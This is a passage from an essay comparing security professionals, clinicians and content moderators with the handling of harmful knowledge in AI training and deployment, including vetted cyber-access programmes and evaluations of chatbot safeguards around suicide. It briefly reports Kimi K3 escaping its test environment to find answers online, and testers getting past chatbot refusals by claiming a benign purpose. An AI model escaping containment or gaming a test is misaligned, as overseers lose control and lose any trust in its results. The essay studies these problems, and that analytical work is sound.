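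The case shows that professional knowledge does not keep people honest, but it is less clear that such knowledge caused the crimes. Instead of writing their own ransomware, the men used software and a website belonging to a criminal group called BlackCat, which took 20% of any ransom. After that share, each man made about $320,000 from the one successful attack.

Martino also exploited the trust of his employer's clients, which required no hacking. While negotiating for five ransomware victims, he told BlackCat how much their insurance would cover and what they were prepared to pay, the US Department of Justice reported when he pleaded guilty. BlackCat paid him for the information. Investigators later seized $10 million of his assets, so this part of the scheme probably paid far better than the attacks.

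#### How often trained insiders offend

Nobody seems to know how often people with this training turn to crime. Convictions leave out offenders the police don't catch, so three convictions in an industry that employs millions don't establish that the rate is tiny. An estimate would also require the number of people with the relevant training and access, which few employers publish.

Studies of known offenders cannot give the rate either. In 2005 researchers from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employers' computers, and found that 86% of the offenders had held technical jobs. This is unsurprising, since people in technical jobs have the access, and it doesn't show how common sabotage is among technical workers. If 43 of 50 saboteurs (86%) came from a technical workforce of 50,000, fewer than one technical worker in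 a thousand would be a saboteur.

A better study would follow both people who took a course such as Calgary's and similar people who did not. Without such a study, the safest conclusion is that most trained defenders do not become attackers, but those who do can cause great harm before anyone notices. The BlackCat scheme, for example, lasted for months inside companies that specialized in detecting criminals.

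### Why a model cannot check permission

The sheriff in Iowa could read the letter, question the two men and telephone the officials who had hired them. A language model usually has only the user's request, and an attacker can claim to have permission as easily as a tester can. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code, or to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers have also got in the way of people who want to repair their code.

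An honest human tester also works for one side at a time, whereas a developer offers the same model to a hospital and to the gang that wants to attack it. The developer can train the model to refuse plainly criminal requests, such as a request to steal passwords, but much defensive and offensive work looks identical until someone decides what to do with the result.

Calgary's safeguards do not transfer to AI training either. They worked because the students could read a contract, feel embarrassed in front of a partner and fear prison.

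A model may exceed its permission even when no criminal is involved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a closed test environment and found the answers to the test online. A human tester who did this would have seriously breached the agreed scope.

### Vetted access

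Since a request reveals so little, developers have begun to check the customer instead. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). The programme uses identity checks and objective criteria, which OpenAI hoped would let small organisations qualify as well as large ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*).

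In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* explains that members of Daybreak Blue get OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Members of Daybreak Red get models trained specially for security, which can also help with attacks. Red requires separate approval, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue.

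The terms closely follow those of a penetration test. OpenAI says members may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. They may not create malware, steal data or carry out destructive tests. Applicants must identify themselves and give their professional reasons for wanting access.

The most capable model in the programme is GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* states that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. OpenAI rates the model's security abilities "Critical" on the company's own risk scale.

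Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and developed working exploits, or ways to attack through a flaw, for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

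The model also showed that an intruder could do more with 30 known Firefox flaws than previously reported. This is strong evidence that defenders can need the ability to attack.

Anthropic began a similar programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, but did not release it to the public. One early result was the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

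These results show that defenders benefit, but they give little evidence about whether vetting keeps attackers out. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Goldberg, Martin and Martino had the kind of jobs that such a programme looks for in applicants. A criminal could also steal an approved customer's password.

Vetting still helps after a customer has been given access. It ties each request to a named customer, much as the electronic lock at Calgary recorded who had entered the laboratory, and the developer can watch for suspicious work and close the account. This works only if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

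The main harm is to defenders who are not granted access. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them and no time to apply. Criminals may attack that program with whatever model they can get.

### Removing attack material from training

A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot vet the people who download them. Moonshot instead trained its model on less attack material. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it explained that it did not want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

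*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with nothing removed.

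The comparison tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, using Constantin's figures for the other two models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
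| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still improved on its predecessor by about 48 points, compared with the roughly 57 it would have gained if Moonshot had removed nothing. Roughly five-sixths of the gain in hacking ability therefore came from something else.

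General programming skill is the most likely source. A person who understands in detail how a program works can often see how to make it fail, and no filter can remove that understanding from a model built to write software. RogerDearnaley expected skills to be harder to filter out than facts for a similar reason.

Moonshot AI's cuts might also have had more effect if made earlier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the model had already been through pretraining when Moonshot made these cuts. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed material before pretraining began.

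Even the predecessor, Kimi K3, was dangerous in some settings. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes studied it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they judged it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way in. A model that scores 81% on Moonshot's test, where Kimi K3 scored 33%, is hardly safe to give to an attacker.

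An attacker can also get around the removal by fine-tuning the model on attack material, which anyone with the parameters can do, or by using DeepSeek's model, which already scores higher. Moonshot argues that closed models available to the public for at least three months are still more capable than its own. That is a reason to think the release adds little danger, although Moonshot, unlike the developer of a closed model, cannot ban a user.

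#### The cost to defenders

Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has checked for years. This is true, and it supports the release, but it is also an argument against the removal. The organisations most likely to rely on an open model are those that cannot get into a vetted programme, and the version they receive is less able to show which of their flaws an intruder could use.

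The size of the loss is unknown, because Moonshot's test measured only attacks. Many defensive tasks, such as applying a known patch or rewriting unsafe code, may need little of what the company removed. If so, the released model could be almost as useful to defenders as the other version. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions the same old programs and counting the flaws each one finds and correctly fixes.

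No one has run that comparison yet, but the 9.5 points probably understate how heavily the burden of removal falls on defenders, because a skilled gang can retrain the model or switch to another, while a hospital with one overworked technician will use it unmodified.

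## Clinicians

Every medical student learns how drugs kill, while only some security workers learn to break into computers. A doctor cannot prescribe a medicine safely without knowing how much of it is dangerous. Students also learn the signs of abuse, such as a bruise on a baby too young to crawl, or a broken bone that doesn't fit the parents' story. An abusive parent could use the same knowledge to hide an injury.

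Most medical knowledge that could be used to harm people is in any medical library. The profession controls who may act on this knowledge but makes little effort to keep it secret. Medical schools select their students, a regulator licenses the graduates, and senior doctors supervise them for several years. Pharmacists check prescriptions, and the law requires records of the most dangerous drugs. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence, and with it access to patients and drugs.

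In Ludwig Edelstein's translation of the Hippocratic oath, an ancient Greek text, the doctor swears not to "give a deadly drug to anybody who asked for it" or suggest one. The promise assumes that doctors know which drugs are deadly and that people will ask for them. Most students who take an oath today use a modern one. In the World Medical Association's version, doctors promise not to use medical knowledge to violate human rights, even under threat. It is hard to establish whether such promises change what doctors do, because researchers would need to compare students who made them with similar students who did not.

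### Asking about suicide

The best evidence on how hearing about a dangerous subject affects people comes from suicide. Clinicians learn to ask patients directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, but many people fear that the question could plant the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

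Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested the fear that asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts. They randomly assigned classes, with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. In a second survey two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked those questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally distressed, both right after the first survey and two days later.

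Students already at risk did no worse. If their first survey included the questions, students who had previously attempted suicide reported fewer suicidal thoughts, and depressed students were less distressed. Some may have been relieved to be asked. But the trial cannot rule out a small harm. By a rough calculation, its main result is consistent with anything from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about two and a half. The trial also followed students for only two days.

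Later reviews agree that asking people about suicide does not appear to harm them. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues found no harm in their review of 17 studies, eight of them randomised trials, but want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study that repeatedly questioned children aged 8 to 12, some of whom had already had suicidal thoughts. Answering the questions one week did not make these higher-risk children more likely to report suicidal thoughts the next.

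*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* warns that asking a patient "You do not feel suicidal, do you?" may discourage an honest answer. It also cites a survey in which fewer than half of family doctors had formal training in assessing suicide risk.

The feedback people receive after answering may matter too. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* analyses a trial in which people took an online test for depression and some received automatic feedback. The researchers found no general harm, but could not rule out that feedback not tailored to the person was associated with more suicidal thoughts. They had not designed the trial to settle this, so the result only justifies further study.

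Lessons about suicide can also help. Signs of Suicide, an American school programme, teaches teenagers to notice depression and warning signs in themselves and their friends, and to tell an adult. Aseltine, James and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, randomly assigned 4,133 students in nine high schools to take part or not. About three months later, students who had taken part reported fewer suicide attempts and knew more about depression. Most of the drug courses did less well, perhaps because few taught students so clearly what to do when they saw a problem.

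### Publicising suicide

News reports about suicide can do harm. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies that compared suicides before and after media coverage. In the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. In a country with 500 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean 65 more deaths that month.

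Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose suicide some young readers reportedly imitated. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that readers may identify with the dead person, come to see suicide as an acceptable response to trouble, or learn a method. The rise in total suicides suggests that some people died who would otherwise have lived, since switching from one method to another would not change the total.

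Coverage of suicide in general seems much less dangerous. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, which could be due to chance. But only five studies measured this, usually over a day or so, and they counted helpful and harmful articles together.

None of this evidence comes from randomised trials. The estimates for celebrities varied widely, and there were signs that some studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Grief for an admired person might also affect people no matter how carefully journalists wrote. Even so, all 14 studies in the main analysis found a rise.

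Some stories about suicide may protect people. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the media can reduce the risk of suicide as well as raise it. The protective effect is named after Papageno, a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who gives up the idea of killing himself when three boys remind him that he has another choice. Following the same reasoning, guidelines for journalists advise against glorifying a suicide or discussing the method, and recommend telling readers where to find help.

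A clinician's question and a detailed news story both bring suicide to mind, but the question offers no method and no admired person to imitate. The clinician can also act on the patient's answer, whereas an editor doesn't know which readers are in danger. No experiment cited here compares the two directly, and the studies of clinicians' questions mostly measure survey answers, while those of news stories measure deaths. Still, the evidence suggests that the danger comes mainly from the method and the example rather than the subject itself.

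Filtering every document about suicide out of the training data would remove the clinician's question along with the news story. The journalists' guidelines are closer to recontextualisation, except that journalists who follow them leave out one kind of fact.

### Whether medical training forms character

Doctors may behave well because medical school taught them to, because it selected people who would, or because somebody is watching. Formal teaching about conduct is fairly new. LeBlanc (2007) notes in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records* that most medical schools' curricula did not mention professionalism a few decades earlier.

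Students also learn from what they see. In the 1990s the sociologist Frederic Hafferty described medicine's "hidden curriculum", the lessons that students take from jokes, habits and promotions. A lecture on respect has much less effect if a senior doctor mocks a patient an hour later. A developer could create a similar conflict by training a model on a document about honesty and then rewarding answers that merely please users. Examples can outweigh good intentions in models, since fine-tuning on bad medical advice can produce emergent misalignment.

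Some researchers think this hidden teaching makes students less caring. In 2009 Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues reported that empathy fell among students at an American medical school in their third year, when they began to spend much more time with patients. Jerry Colliver and colleagues reviewed the research a year later and argued that the reported falls were very small and that too many students had not replied.

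The questionnaires also asked students to rate themselves, and a student who has learned how hard it is to listen to a frightened patient may give a lower rating without treating patients any worse. Others may withdraw to protect themselves from distress, a risk that content moderators also face. Several later studies outside the United States found no fall in scores. The evidence doesn't show that medical school makes people callous, though it also gives little reason to think that they become kinder by gaining medical knowledge.

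#### Early misconduct and later discipline

Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, looked for early signs of bad conduct. They identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state medical boards had later disciplined, and compared them with 469 graduates of the same schools who had not been disciplined. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined collected criticisms of behaviour from the old student files.

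Unprofessional behaviour appeared in the files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as grades and medical specialty, students with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline. The strongest predictor was repeated irresponsibility, such as missing clinics or failing to follow up on a patient's care, which appeared in the files of 20 disciplined doctors and four of the others. Poor grades were a much weaker predictor.

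The study suggests that some problems last from medical school into practice, which is a reason to watch students closely, but it doesn't give schools a good way to decide whom to expel. Suppose medical boards eventually discipline 10 of every 1,000 graduates. At the study's rates, about four of those ten would have a record of unprofessional behaviour as students, but so would about 190 of the other 990. Papadakis and colleagues expect many such students to improve with training and experience.

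Few of the offences involved using medical knowledge to hurt anyone. The most common category was the doctor's own use of drugs or alcohol, and about 5% of the violations were for improperly prescribing or acquiring controlled drugs.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, had a medical education, a licence and the trust of his patients. The Shipman Inquiry, a public investigation led by the judge Janet Smith, found that he had killed at least 215 of them over 24 years. He usually injected them with diamorphine, a strong painkiller. According to the Health Foundation, the inquiry later included his years as a junior hospital doctor and raised the total to about 250.

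An early warning came in 1976, when a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to obtain another opioid for his own use. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, let him go on practising.

Shipman also controlled much of the evidence. A single doctor could certify a cause of death, so he certified the deaths of people he had killed. A cremation required a second doctor's signature, but the second doctor usually relied on what Shipman said. The inquiry concluded that the system had neither deterred nor detected him.

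In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, reported that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The detective who investigated found no substance in her concerns and closed the case in April. Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest, as the Shipman Inquiry describes in its second report. He had forged the last victim's will, and her daughter, a solicitor, went to the police. Investigators then found that he had added false symptoms to patients' computer records after they died, because the computer had stored the true dates of the changes.

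The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quotes Smith's complaint that the GMC had focused "too much on being fair to doctors". Smith also criticised doctors' unwillingness to report one another. But the inquiry did not directly blame the GMC for the murders, because the GMC never had enough information to discover them.

New controls followed slowly. A 2006 law required health organisations to appoint officers to oversee controlled drugs. Since 2012 British doctors have had to show, normally every five years, that they are fit to practise. Since September 2024 an independent medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate.

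These controls rely less on a doctor's good character than the old system did. They also use information from outside the consulting room. Many of Shipman's victims were elderly, so a single death could seem natural, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared many deaths. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later calculated that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised an alarm in the mid-1980s.

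### Chatbots and people at risk of suicide

Many people now tell a chatbot what they might once have told a doctor or no one. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had used chatbots.

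People often reveal distress gradually, while talking about something else. To test how well models notice this, Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and makes five worrying remarks, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". None explicitly mentions a crisis, but together they should cause concern.

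One version puts all five remarks in the last message, and the other spreads them across the conversation. The support workers decided how strong a response each case required, from suggesting help to putting the user's task aside. The table shows how often each model's last reply met their standard.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
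| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected nearly identical responses in both versions. Peart and colleagues ran the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their products, so the products may do better. The scripted user also never answered questions about their wellbeing.

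Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap well. When the signs appeared together, every model offered some support in at least 94% of conversations, so all of them had learned that such remarks matter. But they did not reliably connect the remarks across a conversation or give them priority over the user's request. Training on text about suicide and depression is probably necessary for noticing veiled signs, but these results suggest it isn't sufficient.

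Clinicians also miss signs of suicide risk. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

#### Recognising risk and knowing what to do

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) separated how well models recognize suicidal or self-harm content from how they respond to it. Eight models received real social media posts about suicide or self-harm, in one condition with labels describing that content. With the labels, Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 1.2% of posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, compared with 12.9% without them. But the share of its replies with at least one safety problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Across the models, the problems included irrelevant sources of help and inappropriate advice to escalate.

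In another condition, the models received a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging a person's distress, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support. Safety problems fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9–3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a problem. Another language model graded the replies and may have favoured those that followed the protocol's structure, but the improvement is very large. The models needed instruction in what to do, which is much of what clinical training adds to a textbook.

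A sympathetic tone can make a bad response seem appropriate. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots rated warm replies as appropriate even when suicide experts did not.

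#### Withholding methods

A model has to discuss suicide with a person in danger without telling them how to do it. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old and received harmful content 44% of the time. When the chatbot refused, they often got an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. Other models made the opposite mistake and refused harmless questions such as "What is suicide?"

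Distinguishing levels of risk is especially hard. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, mostly of older models. Chatbots handled questions about very high or very low risk fairly well, but not those in between. In one of the studies, none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

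It is easier to recognise distress without knowing suicide methods than to recognise fraud without knowing how it is committed. A developer could therefore keep clinical guidance and accounts of recovery in the training data while removing instructions for suicide. This would follow the journalists' guidelines, but some dangerous facts would have to stay, because nurses and worried parents need to know when a dose is too high. For such facts, the model must decide from the conversation when to withhold an answer, which is harder when signs of distress are scattered.

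### The licence, the supervisor and the patient record

Elbarbary and colleagues recommend independent clinical testing before release, which could take the place of a licence. Zuromski and colleagues observe that companies can currently choose the measures by which they judge their own chatbots. California and New York require the makers of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, but Peart and colleagues point out that these laws do not cover distress that emerges indirectly.

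A licence also works because a doctor can lose it. A model has no career to protect, so any penalty would have to fall on the company. Companies replace their models often, and a new version may respond differently, so each would need its own test.

A second model could act as a supervisor. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a system in which one copy of GPT-4o talked to the user, another watched for risk and a third recorded a structured assessment. The system completed a full assessment most of the time. But a supervisor with the same training as the model it supervises may miss the same signs, and one that reads only the latest message will miss signs scattered across the conversation. The second signature on Shipman's cremation forms failed as a safeguard for a similar reason. The second doctor did not gather independent evidence.

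A human supervisor can also phone a patient or arrange a visit, while a chatbot usually gives the user a number to call. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had suggested calling a crisis line, but none of the adults reported doing so, and some found the suggestion distressing.

Stored conversations could serve as a patient record and help a model connect remarks made weeks apart. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how the way earlier messages are presented affects a model's response to growing risk. According to Peart and colleagues, models intervened appropriately in 50% of ordinary five-message conversations, but in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt contained all the messages and an instruction to consider them all. A developer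 could therefore have a program summarise earlier signs of risk before the model replies, although many users might not want a company to keep such a summary.

A medical record also contains what other people have observed, including test results and relatives' concerns. A chatbot's record normally contains only what the user chose to type, and the company that runs the chatbot keeps it. To find a pattern of harm like Shipman's, an outside body would need conversations from many users and information about what happened to them afterwards. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their risk of suicide rose or fell.

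## Content moderators

Content moderators review social media posts and remove those that break a site's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) describes moderators who have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands of decisions in a shift. Much of what they see is harmless spam, but they also see hate speech, murders and the sexual abuse of children.

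Many content moderators work for outsourcing companies. One of these, Sama, provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from an office in Nairobi, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Unlike clinicians, moderators need no licence and seldom learn what happens to the people in the content they review.

Content moderators' experience supports both sides of the argument about including harmful material in training data. Moderators get better at spotting harmful posts partly by seeing a lot of them, but many say that seeing them caused lasting injury.

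### Why moderators need context

A moderator compares each post with the company's written rules and decides which rules, if any, the post breaks. The moderator often can't tell from the words alone. The number 88 can be code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, or it can be the year somebody was born. Someone who quotes a racist speech may be endorsing it, reporting on it or mocking the speaker.

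In 2021 Facebook users in Ethiopia called Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, a "snake" and claimed that he threatened the Amhara, another ethnic group. Three weeks after the first post against him, a group of men followed him home and shot him, as Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. "Snake" is unlikely to appear on a list of banned words. To see the danger, a moderator had to know about the war in Tigray and what the word meant in that context.

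Meta, which owns Facebook, made the opposite mistake in Kenya. It removed a comment criticising a group of voters because the comment used "tugeges", a word on Meta's list of slurs. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, overturned the removal and found in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* that Meta had suppressed political speech. Rachel Olpengs, who coordinates a Kenyan coalition on content moderation, said in the Board's *The Most Important Thing* that the decision mattered because the Board had looked beyond the word itself.

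Companies have tried for years to automate content moderation, but they still need people to do it. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to changes in slang and to phrases that are friendly in one country but may be threats in another.

### How the work affects moderators

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Earlier surveys recruited moderators anonymously online, so people whom the job had hurt may have been more likely to respond. The 80% response rate in this survey makes that bias less of a problem.

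| Result | Earlier online surveys | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Distress at a level associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also reported more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering. Moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were no worse off than those who saw it less often.

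The survey questioned moderators only once and had no comparison group from another job, so it cannot show how much of their distress came from the work. Moderators who found the job unbearable may have left before the survey. Half of the surveyed moderators who had moved from customer support said moderating had improved their wellbeing. Still, the link between distress and daily exposure is what one would expect if the material does harm.

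#### The settlement and the Kenyan cases

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the company had failed to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing.

The most severe injuries on record come from Kenya, where 185 former moderators sued Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed the 144 who volunteered. He classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). One woman became afraid of patterns of dots after seeing maggots come out of a decomposing hand.

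*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on medical reports and other court papers. Symptoms lasted at least a year after the moderators left the job, and at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Moderators first had 70 seconds to review each item, and later 50. Confidentiality agreements kept many of them from telling their families, or even a therapist, what they had seen.

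These figures don't give the rate of PTSD among moderators in general. The people assessed had joined a lawsuit and volunteered for the assessment, and they had also lost their jobs, which is itself distressing. But even if none of the 41 claimants who did not take part had severe PTSD, about 63% of all the claimants did.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost an appeal on that point in September 2024 (ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that in November a Kenyan human rights group was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing.

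### What reduces the harm

Meta told Stockwell that its moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Two experiments suggest that such tools can help. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that removing colour eased the emotional effect on reviewers at Google, but the reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let online workers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced the emotional effect without making the workers slower or less accurate. Both experiments measured short-term mood, so they cannot show whether blurring prevents PTSD.

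Rotation moves moderators between disturbing and ordinary material. In their survey, Spence and DeMarco found that only daily exposure was associated with more distress, which gives some reason to try rotation. But they didn't randomly assign moderators to schedules. Rotation also exposes more people to the worst material.

The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services reported less secondary trauma but no less general distress. The earlier surveys had found no benefit. About 40% of moderators thought the services had improved their mental health, but this is weak evidence of an actual improvement. Moderators who doubted that the services were confidential were considerably more distressed. Employers could address this concern immediately by keeping counsellors' records away from managers.

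### Whether moderators come to believe what they review

In February 2019, The Verge published Casey Newton's investigation of an office in Phoenix, Arizona, where people moderated Facebook for the outsourcing company Cognizant. Current and former employees told Newton that some of them had begun to accept the conspiracy theories they reviewed. One promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. Another had come to question parts of the history of the Holocaust, and a third no longer believed that terrorists carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

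Newton spoke to about a dozen people from one office. Their accounts may be accurate, but they cannot show how often moderators' beliefs changed or whether the posts they reviewed were the cause. Colleagues who talk about conspiracy theories all day may also persuade each other.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the illusory truth effect: people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

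Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. In the terms used for games about fake news, their response bias shifted towards belief, with no clear change in discernment.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared for false headlines when moderators had to judge accuracy the first time they saw them. However, judging accuracy seems to help only people who already know the relevant facts. In research described by The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, it protected people from errors on well-known facts, such as which planet is closest to the sun, but not on obscure facts about American presidents.

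*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that a general warning beforehand that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect, but cues about whether a particular statement was true did change it. For training data, this suggests testing labels on each false document, as *Safety Pretraining* did with harmful passages, before relying on one general instruction.

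Repetition does affect moderators, but the evidence that it turns them into conspiracy theorists is weak. A rise of three percentage points within one session is much smaller than the change it would take to make someone doubt the Holocaust. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with further exposures, and a moderator may see the same claim hundreds of times. However, the headlines in their study came from an experimental task, not from the moderators' own work.

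Ordinary persuasion may explain Newton's cases better. A conspiracy video gives arguments for its claim, and a moderator with 30 seconds to review it has no time to look for counterarguments. Students in McGuire's experiments also became less sure of their beliefs after encountering unanswered objections.

### Detecting toxicity after filtering

If moderators learn to recognise abuse by seeing it, a model trained on less of it might be worse at recognising it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained models on two large collections of web text after removing different amounts of toxic (rude, hateful or threatening) text. Filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at identifying it.

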